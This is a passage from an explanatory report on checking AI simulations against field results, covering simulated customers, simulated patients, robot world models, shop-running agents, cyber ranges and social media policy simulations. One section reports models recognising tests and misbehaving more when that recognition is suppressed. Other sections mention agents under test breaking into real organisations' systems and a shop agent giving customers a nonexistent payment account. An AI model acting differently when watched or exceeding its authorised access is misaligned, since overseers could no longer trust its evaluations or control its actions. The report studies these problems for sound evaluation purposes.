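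The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete 18 of the tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, at 0% compared with 30.8% with these participants, and overestimated it on moderately difficult tasks, at 60% compared with 39.0%.

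The way the researchers chose the tasks probably explains part of the first result. A task with a long-run success rate of 20% with the simulator has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row and being placed in the hardest group. A new set of runs would then look better even with the same simulator. Running the simulator again on the chosen tasks would show how much of the underestimate remains. The overestimate at 60% is harder to explain this way, although it comes from only three tasks.

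The simulator fitted some groups worse than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant, but the difference between the American dialects was. Among participants over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the second group had only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect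 from that of other differences between the groups.

The second group's calibration is worse largely because its success rate is lower. The researchers' choice of tasks set the simulator's average at 50%, so a group with a success rate of 39.4%, the figure for all ages, must have a calibration error of roughly 11 points or more. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers wouldn't discover that the agent served these customers worse.

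Testing with simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on how the agent carries out tasks and might neglect its ability to notice that a customer is confused.

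### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that simulated customers are two to three times as likely as people to use polite words, and that success rates with them can differ substantially from those with people. Both also found that prompting the simulator differently does not reliably fix these problems. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants but rose by 5.5 for the oldest speakers of Standard American English. Telling it that the customer was from Kenya made the fit to Kenyan participants 8.6 points worse.

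The two studies differ on message length. In the second study, simulated customers wrote 13.4 words per message, within the range of the human groups. The studies also differ on the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues emphasise inflated success, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. The disagreement can't be traced to one cause, because the studies used different agents, tasks and definitions of difficulty, and Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues from the instructions. Part of the 15.1-point error that Seshadri and colleagues found may also be ordinary variation between people. Zhou and colleagues measured that variation at 8.1 points on their own tasks, but the other study has no equivalent figure.

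### Simulated patients and medical advice

A trial of medical advice found a wider gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK scenarios about a health problem. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

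The researchers also repeated the exercise with GPT-4o playing the patient, in 300 conversations with the same three assistants.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using an assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using an assistant | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

Participants with an assistant did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming conditions. Transcripts suggest two reasons. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. And although the assistants mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of all conversations, participants often didn't include it in their answers. A simulated patient has an advantage in picking out a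 relevant condition, because GPT-4o can recognise a sensible diagnosis even when instructed to have no medical knowledge.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about 3 points higher on average when choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores showed no relationship with any assistant. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right action in all ten runs or in none.

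Bean and colleagues preregistered the design and analysis plan for their trial with people but added the simulated patients afterwards, so the comparison with simulation is more exploratory than the main result. The comparison also used only one model and one prompt to simulate patients, and its assistants date from 2024. Newer assistants may ask better questions, which would help most with people who leave out details. A simulated patient who describes every symptom could therefore understate that improvement.

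### What people playing a role can stand for

The participants in all three studies were also pretending. Their behavior can still show how people phrase requests, overlook details and misread replies, which is enough to reveal that a simulator's users are too orderly. It is weaker evidence about motives, because someone paid to describe a headache from a script doesn't feel pain or fear, and someone paid to return an air purifier has no money at stake in the return.

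Quality control can make the remaining role-players even more cooperative. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations, partly on whether the participant had made a reasonable effort to complete the task. A participant who lost patience and left might have failed, though many real customers do that. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

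*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses real conversations instead of role-play. It draws on 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a language model received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of all real customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Testing a sales agent on these simulated customers would therefore make pressing people look more effective than it is.

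Chen treats the simulator's larger error for non-buyers than for buyers as the main failure, but that conclusion is less secure. The simulator saw only the conversation and a profile, which don't reveal everything customers know about their own intentions. Suppose that, after identical conversations, half the customers express interest and later buy, and half refuse and leave. A perfect simulator would express interest half the time in both groups, so it would appear to overstate interest among non-buyers and understate it among buyers. Chen saw roughly this pattern after telling the simulator that it could lose interest. The average error almost disappeared, but the difference between the groups remained. The simulator's excess interest under the ordinary prompt is better evidence of a fault, though it comes from one service, and people have not yet checked the model's labels.

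### Simulators as a repeatable comparison

Developers can reply that they need the same customer every time, rather than a human one, so that they can compare two agents or two versions of one. Zhou and colleagues agree that simulators remain valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with a human partner, offers some support. In its experiments, a simulated partner's help improved an agent's results with each of four simulators, although the size of the benefit varied.

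For this use, the simulated user must at least follow its script. *UserProxyBench* (2026) measures this separately from realism, and reports that the simulated user broke its script in nearly a quarter of successful conversations on tau-bench's tasks. In one, the user gave a phone number before the agent asked for it, which removed the step the task was meant to test. Developers can find such breaches without recruiting anyone.

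A comparison that uses a consistent script can still be unfair. Suppose the phone charger shop is choosing between two help-desk agents, one that asks for missing details and one that guesses them. If simulated customers put everything in their first message, both agents might resolve 75% of cases. With real customers, the agent that asks might resolve 70% and the one that guesses 50%. Other simulators may share this flaw. Caban adds that raters who agree about simulated conversations may only be agreeing about a distorted input.

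Making simulators seem more human may not help either. In the coding study *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators could not reliably tell simulated users from real ones. But *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods with 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, and found that a simulator can seem more human yet be less accurate. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, one way of adding a personality made the messages harder to tell from human ones, but increased the error in the agent's overall success rate from 21 to 34 points. The paper's own method reduced it to 12.

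Testing the developers' reply directly would require checking whether several agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators. Both tau-bench studies used a single agent with people, and Kantharuban and Mueller say their work also leaves this question open. There is some evidence from other tasks. Zhou and colleagues cite SimulatorArena, a 2025 study of 18 assistants in mathematics tutoring and writing, which found that simulators given user profiles agreed better with human evaluations.

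Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. A small set can expose only large errors. With 50 independent conversations, a success rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A developer would need roughly 1,400 conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between agents whose true success rates are 64% and 69%.

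## Testing the same AI system in simulation and in the field

In a field trial, the validator runs the same AI system first in the simulated world and then in the target system, and compares the results. This changes the whole environment, whereas replacing simulated customers with people changes one part of the test. Roboticists have developed these paired tests furthest, because a robot arm can repeat a short task dozens of times from nearly the same starting position and anyone can see whether it succeeded.

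### Three ways to measure agreement

The validator runs several controllers, which are programs that turn camera images into movements (roboticists call them policies). Each controller i gets a real success rate R_i and a simulated one S_i. Three statistics summarise how well the rates agree:

- **Pearson correlation**, the measure of fit to a straight line, is r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²), where R̄ and S̄ are the averages.
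- **Mean maximum rank violation** measures costly errors in order. For each controller, the validator finds the others that the simulation wrongly places above or below it, notes the largest real gap among them, and averages these gaps over all controllers.
- **Mean error** is the average of S_i − R_i. The mean absolute error ignores the signs.

Suppose four controllers produce these results:

| Controller | A | B | C | D |
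|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated success | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

Each simulated success rate S equals 40 + R/2, where R is the real rate, so the correlation is 1. The simulation also ranks the controllers correctly, so the rank violation is 0. But it overestimates their success rates by 30, 20, 10 and 0 points, an average of 15. A developer can rely on this simulation to choose the best controller, but one who requires 50% success before installing a robot would accept controller A, which in reality fails four times out of five. The simulation also halves every improvement, so a real gain of 20 points appears as 10.

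If the simulation had given C 80% and D 70%, the mean error would still be 15 points, but the correlation would fall to 0.8 and the rank violation would rise to 10.

### Video models compared with real robots

Conventional robot simulators calculate forces and collisions. Many recent ones instead use a video model trained on recordings of real robots. The model predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's latest action. The controller then responds to the predicted image as if it came from a camera, and the cycle repeats.

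In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this kind on about 600 recordings per task, which one person could collect in around six hours. They tested four types of controller, at several stages of training, on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate, and sweeping small pieces into a tray. Each controller started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulation and on the real robot.

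Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated on all four tasks. On every task except block-pushing, the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can use the simulator to pick promising candidates, but only when one controller does substantially better than another. This limit is sensible given only 20 trials. If a controller succeeds in 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 27% to 73%.

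Wang and colleagues also tried the simulator as a source of training data, with people operating the simulated robot to record demonstrations. This tests for simulator overfitting, because a controller that had learned the simulator's quirks should do badly elsewhere. Four of the five test tasks used a real robot, and the fifth used a physics simulator. Diffusion Policy, one type of controller, scored 87.9% after training on simulated demonstrations and 90.3% after training on real ones. The corresponding scores were 76.2% and 73.6% for ACT, another type, and 73.1% and 88.8% for π0.5, a large pretrained controller. They describe the overall results as comparable, which fits Diffusion Policy and ACT better than π0.5.

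In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared their simulator with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-robot trials in many places. They ran eight controllers in simulation, starting from the opening camera images of RoboArena trials, and produced 4,186 videos. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.970, slightly lower than if the simulation had only swapped two controllers next to each other in the ranking.

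The result depended on how they scored the videos. A generated object sometimes vanishes as the gripper closes on it, and a judge who can only answer "success" or "failure" would blame the controller. Jeon and colleagues therefore had a language model score each video from 0 to 5, with partial credit for progress made before the simulation broke down. This improved the correlation with the leaderboard for both of the judges they tried:

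| Judge | Score from 0 to 5 | Success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

Because the scoring gives partial credit, a buyer can't work out from an average score of 3.5 how often the robot will finish the job.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. Scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the simulator could evaluate robots before anyone sends them there. But nobody tested the controllers in a real mine. The correlation shows that changing the background hardly affected the simulated results. If dust and poor light would change which controller works best in a real mine, the high correlation would suggest that the simulator is missing those effects.

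Realistic video does not guarantee that the simulation predicts the right outcome. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined entries to a public competition from more than 100 teams. The study joined 324,000 generated video segments into full episodes of 20 to 30 segments each (roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes), and people rated how well each episode matched the real trial. Entries that kept objects recognisable from frame to frame tended to get high ratings (correlation 0.88). Entries with stable backgrounds tended to get low ones (−0.45), partly because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but shows none of the robot's actions or their effects. The rating scale inflated the correlation with visual quality, because it gave 3 points for a correct outcome in a realistic video but only 2 for a correct outcome in a flawed one.

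### Simulators compared with other simulators

Some of the highest published correlations don't involve a real robot. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.978 over five controllers between results from its video model and results from RoboTwin, a physics simulator. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 over eight controllers, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points, when compared with another physics simulator, LIBERO.

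These tests show that a video model can imitate a physics simulator, which is useful if the simulator is slow or hard to set up. They do not measure how well either one represents a real robot. If LIBERO's results correlated with real-world results at only 0.6, a video model that correlated with LIBERO at 0.99 would correlate with real-world results at between 0.48 and 0.71. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence from controllers acting inside the model comes from simulation.

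*BWM* describes a separate hardware test with quite different results. One controller attempted six tasks 25 times each on a real robot arm and in several video models. These included one version of BWM trained only on recordings of successful attempts and another trained on failures as well.

| Success rate | Real robot | BWM, with failures | BWM, successes only | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
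| Fold a towel | 64% | 88% | 100% | 76% |
| Open a drawer | 56% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Stack cups | 52% | 44% | 64% | 56% |
| Push a ball to a target | 32% | 36% | 96% | 80% |
| Push a block off a platform | 64% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 36% | 24% | 84% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error, in points | – | 14.7 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Correlation with the real robot | – | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

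Results from Ctrl-World, an earlier video model, correlated slightly better than BWM's with those from the physics simulator RoboTwin (0.986), but matched hardware results much less closely than the full version of BWM did. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since one compares controllers and the other compares tasks for a single controller. Still, a developer who chose a video model by its agreement with RoboTwin would have chosen Ctrl-World.

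The recordings of failures accounted for most of the improvement. A model trained only on successful attempts has little basis for predicting what happens when a gripper misses, and probably predicts success anyway. Without those recordings, BWM was no better than Ctrl-World and showed the robot getting the ball to the target 96% of the time, three times the real rate.

Even the error of 14.7 points is hard to interpret, because 25 trials give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If a simulation had exactly the right success rates, and the real and simulated trials were independent, chance alone would produce an average absolute error of about 11 points. BWM could therefore be more accurate than its measured error. Running 100 trials per task would reduce the error due to chance to about 5 points.

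### What five controllers can settle

A correlation based on a few controllers is very uncertain, even when it is close to 1. The usual way to approximate a confidence interval is to transform the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n controllers. For BWM's 0.978 over five controllers, z is 2.25 and the standard error is 0.71. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.999.

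| Test | Number compared | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWM against RoboTwin | 5 controllers | 0.978 | 0.70 to 0.999 |
| BWM against a real robot | 6 tasks | 0.908 | 0.37 to 0.99 |
| RoboWorld against RoboArena | 8 controllers | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| PrimeSim against LIBERO | 8 controllers | 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.998 |

Running thousands more trials with the same controllers would make each success rate more precise, but the sample would still contain only five or eight controllers. The calculation also treats the controllers as a random sample from a larger population, but researchers rarely choose them that way. The five in the BWM test were versions of one controller trained on 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 100% of the same dataset.

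Simulated and real success rates tend to correlate more strongly when the controllers being tested vary widely in ability. Suppose a simulation's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to how good a controller is. If real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.98. If a developer uses the same simulation to compare finished products whose real success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation will be about 0.51. Testing a simulation on half-trained controllers is therefore a poor way to find out whether developers can use it to choose between good ones.

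In the PrimeSim study, Davies and colleagues also tested a simpler video model, which had a correlation of 0.91 with LIBERO but ranked the best controller last of the top three. Those three controllers succeeded 79.0%, 82.0% and 85.0% of the time in LIBERO. The simpler model underestimated their success rates by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, putting them at 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%.

### Why agreement may fail for a new controller

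If simulated and field results agree for existing controllers, that is evidence about a new controller only if it behaves in broadly similar ways. A video model learns from recordings what usually follows an action. If all the recorded robots approached a mug slowly from the side, the model has to extrapolate to predict what happens when a new controller grabs it quickly from above. The test by Wang and colleagues favoured the simulator in this respect, because they drew the 20 starting arrangements from the same distribution as its training data.

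Errors also grow over time. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) explains that a video model is usually trained to predict the next few images from real ones. In use, it has to continue from its own predictions, which contain small errors it never learned to handle, and each new prediction adds more. In one example, a bowl turned into a shapeless blob within seconds. The paper's remedy is to train the model on its own continuations and reward those that stay closest to the real recording. In a blind comparison, people preferred the improved videos 80% of the time. They judged how the videos looked, so the result doesn't show whether simulated success rates became more accurate. The growing errors could bias the ranking of controllers as well as their scores, because a careful controller that takes 30 seconds over a task gives errors more time to build up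 than one that takes 10.

Training a controller inside the simulation is a harsher test, because the controller may overfit to the simulator. Davies and colleagues trained a controller in PrimeSim for 200 steps. Its success rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9% in PrimeSim and from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO, so almost all of the improvement carried over. Longer training would give the controller more opportunity to overfit to errors in the video model, and a gain in LIBERO may not carry over to a physical robot.

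A validator can test for such failures by leaving out one type of controller. In the example with controllers A to D, rearranging the line S = 40 + R/2 gives a predicted real success rate of R = 2S − 80. A new controller with a simulated rate of 65% should then succeed about 50% of the time on the robot. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, the correction doesn't apply to controllers of that type. Finding this out takes a few real trials, but far fewer than testing every new version on hardware.

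### Shops run by AI agents

Pairing tests is much harder in a shop, because nobody can return real customers to their starting positions. The closest comparison so far involves vending machines.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, created *Vending-Bench*, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine over many months. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. A formula calculates sales from the price, the day of the week, the weather and similar factors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a final net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with.

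In 2025, in an experiment called *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and didn't accept an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15.

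Unlike the employees, the simulated customers in Vending-Bench couldn't ask for a discount. They bought or didn't buy according to the formula. An agent that gives in to pressure could therefore do well in the simulation and badly in the office. However, the benchmark had already shown a more general problem: agents behave erratically over long periods and can do well in one run and fail in another.

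The two results are not a paired test, because the models were different versions and the office shop was a single run. Many of the shop's customers also worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so they may have been harsher than ordinary customers. The comparison can reveal a process missing from the simulation, such as bargaining, but it can't show how much simulated profits overstate real ones.

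In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers. The business mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Several things had changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the models alone. Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to design *Vending-Bench 2*, which adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Because those machines shaped the new simulation, an independent test of it would need a different setting, such as a shop with different customers.

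### Cyber ranges and real networks

A cyber range is an isolated network of computers, built with known weaknesses, where testers measure how far an AI agent can get in an attack. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used a range that represents a company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 14 hours to complete it. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April 2026, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate on this network runs from about 7% to 65%.

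The institute states that its ranges differed from real networks. They had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that many companies use, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. The institute therefore did not claim that Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems.

These omissions matter more in a long attack. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each step. An agent that could complete all 32 steps on an undefended range would then get through only 19% of the time. Agents might behave more cautiously if alerts had consequences, so the range results can't just be multiplied by 19%. Adding defenders to the range would be a better test.

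In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' real systems. These intrusions confirm that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses that nobody planted for a test, at least in some live systems. They don't validate the scores from any particular range. Calculating a real success rate would require knowing how many comparable attempts failed, and the affected organisations were not a random sample of networks. An intrusion also reveals little about the 32-step attack unless it required similar steps against similar defences. Investigators could learn more from such cases by recording which steps an agent completed, where it got stuck and which defences stopped it, then checking whether agents show the same pattern in the ranges.

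### When a model recognises a test

A simulated world can closely match its target system and still give misleading results if the AI system recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. Better graphics or more accurate customer behaviour may not prevent this, because the task itself can reveal the test. For example, a company's entire email archive might consist of ten messages that all relate to one moral dilemma.

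The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to show it transcripts from both tests and real use and ask it to tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. They measured the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one; guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92.

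Researchers also search a model's output during a task, including its reasoning, for remarks about being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits. This method misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down, and a remark doesn't prove that the suspicion changed what the model did.

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition while keeping the task the same. When Anthropic's team suppressed internal patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is stronger evidence than counting a model's remarks about being tested, though changing a model's internals may also affect its behaviour for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment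 by a large international group of experts, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real deployment.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose an agent breaks a company's rules in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of simulated tasks but only 2% of real ones. The agent will then break the rules in 1.8% of simulated tasks (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%) and about 4.9% of real ones.

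Recognising tests can also distort a comparison between two agents. If the newer one recognises tests more often, it may appear to follow the rules better even if both behave the same in real use. A developer should report each agent's score alongside how often it seems to recognise a test. Recognition matters less for measures of ability, such as whether a robot arm can fold a towel, unless the agent has a reason to do worse when tested.

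### Building tests from real use

Building tests from records of real use can make them harder for AI systems to recognise. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such method. Researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the final reply, had a new model write another and checked it for misbehaviour. These conversations were harder for models to distinguish from real use than conventional tests were, because everything before the final reply came from real use.

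Developers can use the method before a model's release to estimate how often a known problem will occur, then test the estimate against field evidence. For example, if the new model misbehaves in 0.2% of regenerated replies, they can check whether it misbehaves at a similar rate in the first weeks of real use.

Replaying recorded conversations works best for single replies. The recorded user was responding to an earlier model, so the developer can't know what that person would have written after a different answer. The problem is larger for agents that take actions. If the new agent issues a refund that the original agent refused, the record doesn't show what would have happened next, so the developer needs a simulated database and perhaps a simulated customer to continue. Old records also lack requests that people will make only once a more capable model is available.

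A developer can reduce these problems by starting a simulation from a real case and simulating only what the records don't contain. For a help desk, the customer's first message, order history and company policy could be real, with a simulated customer taking over after the agent's first new reply. Validators could then measure how quickly simulated conversations diverge from real ones after that point, much as roboticists measure how video models drift from recordings.

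## Policy conclusions drawn from simulators

Paired trials are hardest to arrange for rules that apply to everyone at once, such as an income tax or the way a social network orders its posts. A government can't run the same country under two tax systems to compare them, and few researchers can change a whole platform. Policymakers therefore have more reason than robot developers to rely on a simulation alone, and less chance of finding out later that it was wrong.

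### From a simulated success to a real policy

An argument that moves from "the policy worked in the simulation" to "adopt the policy" needs at least five premises:

1. In the simulation, the outcome was better with the policy than without it.
2. The improvement does not depend on arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a prompt.
3. The simulated policy is the same as the one that officials or companies would put into effect.
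4. Real people and organisations would respond as the simulated ones did, including after they have had time to adapt.
5. The simulation measured the outcome that matters, and the policy has no serious cost that the simulation leaves out.

Running the simulation shows that the policy did better in the simulated world, and sensitivity analysis can show that this result is stable. A conclusion about the real world also depends on premises about the real policy, people's responses and the outcomes that matter, which need evidence from outside the simulation.

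A simulated policy can differ from the real one without anyone noticing. Li and Tao point out that many policies work by changing what people see, what they may do or what an action costs them. If a simulation consists only of agents exchanging messages, its designers may have to represent such a policy as an instruction in the prompt. For example, they might tell simulated taxpayers that audits have become more common without auditing any of them. Li and Tao warn that this substitution can hide real effects as well as produce false ones.

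### Adaptation, missing comparisons and official baselines

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decisions depend partly on the policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose customers of the phone charger shop pay $5 in postage to return a charger, and 4% of orders come back. A simulation with a fixed return rate of 4% predicts that free returns would cost the shop $20 per 100 orders. But once returns are free, some customers may order two types of charger and send one back. If the rate rises to 12%, the cost is $60. More sales records wouldn't help predict this rise, because they all come from a time when customers paid the postage.

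Language models have an advantage over a fixed return rate because they can react to a new rule. But the comparisons with real experiments give little reason to assume that their reactions are the right size.

Another obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened under the alternative that wasn't tried. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, explain that this is why policies can't be tested the way forecasts usually are, by comparing the prediction with what happened. If a simulation predicts that a subsidy will cut unemployment by one point, and unemployment then falls by one point, it might have fallen without the subsidy. A randomised trial solves the problem when officials can give the subsidy to some people and not others. The problem is worse for policies that officials reject because of a simulation. Those policies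 are never tried, so a simulator's errors in ruling out good policies can go unnoticed for years.

Luo and colleagues also worry that once an estimate enters a policy record, later decisions may refer to it and later modellers may calibrate their own simulations to it, even if its makers called it provisional. Suppose a ministry's simulation estimates that a new rule will save 12%, and a second team adjusts its simulation until it also gives 12% because that is the official figure. A report can then cite two simulations that agree, although there is only one independent estimate.

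### Six changes to a simulated social network

Social media is the best area for comparing policy simulations with field evidence, because researchers have tested similar changes in both. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, all played by GPT-4o-mini and based on respondents to a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

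The basic version reproduced three familiar complaints about social media. Users mostly followed people with similar politics, which Larooij and Törnberg measured with the E–I index:

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

Here E is the number of connections between political groups and I is the number within them. The average was −0.84, so about 92% of connections stayed within a group. A few users attracted most of the followers. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and close to 1 if one user has them all, was 0.83. More partisan users tended to have more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variance in follower numbers.

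Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed remedies, running each one five times:

| Change to the platform | Result |
|---|---|
| Show posts from other accounts in order of time | Gini for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Political separation did not fall, and partisan users gained relative influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Most-followed user had 132 followers on average instead of 203. No measurable effect on separation or partisan influence |
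| Favour posts by political opponents | Little effect on any measure |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning ("bridging") | E–I index moved from −0.84 to −0.74. Partisan influence fell substantially, but inequality rose slightly |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little effect on the three problems, though users followed and reposted more |
| Hide user biographies | Little effect |

They conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media, where emotional reposting determines who becomes visible and who gains followers, so fixing them might require more than a better algorithm. They describe the findings as a starting point for further research and say that validation is a persistent challenge.

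Larooij and Törnberg's claim that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms is only partly supported. The basic version of the simulation filled half of each feed with popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. Removing it greatly reduced the inequality in followers, so the algorithm caused much of that inequality in this simulation. The political separation persisted without it.

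They also treat the effects as upper bounds, because they tested more extreme versions of the remedies than a company would probably accept. That holds only if real users would respond no more strongly than simulated ones. The ranking changes also affected only the five posts from strangers, so a company could go further by reordering the whole feed. Two other language models produced the same problems in the basic version, but they tested the remedies with GPT-4o-mini.

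### The same changes on real platforms

Researchers have tested chronological feeds on real users at least twice. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly.

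In the other experiment, run on X in the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed showed no significant change in political attitudes. People who switched in the other direction became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policies and current events, and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Neither switch significantly affected affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party relative to one's own).

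These experiments agree with the simulated chronological feed on some points and not on others:

- **Attention.** They agree that a chronological feed gives less prominence to popular posts. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.
- **Political separation.** They broadly agree that switching off the algorithm does little. On X, it did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.
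- **Partisan influence.** They partly disagree. The simulated chronological feed increased the influence of partisan users, but on X, political activists wrote 21.5% of posts in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic one. Activists are only a rough stand-in for partisan users, and on Facebook and Instagram the chronological feed did contain more political content.

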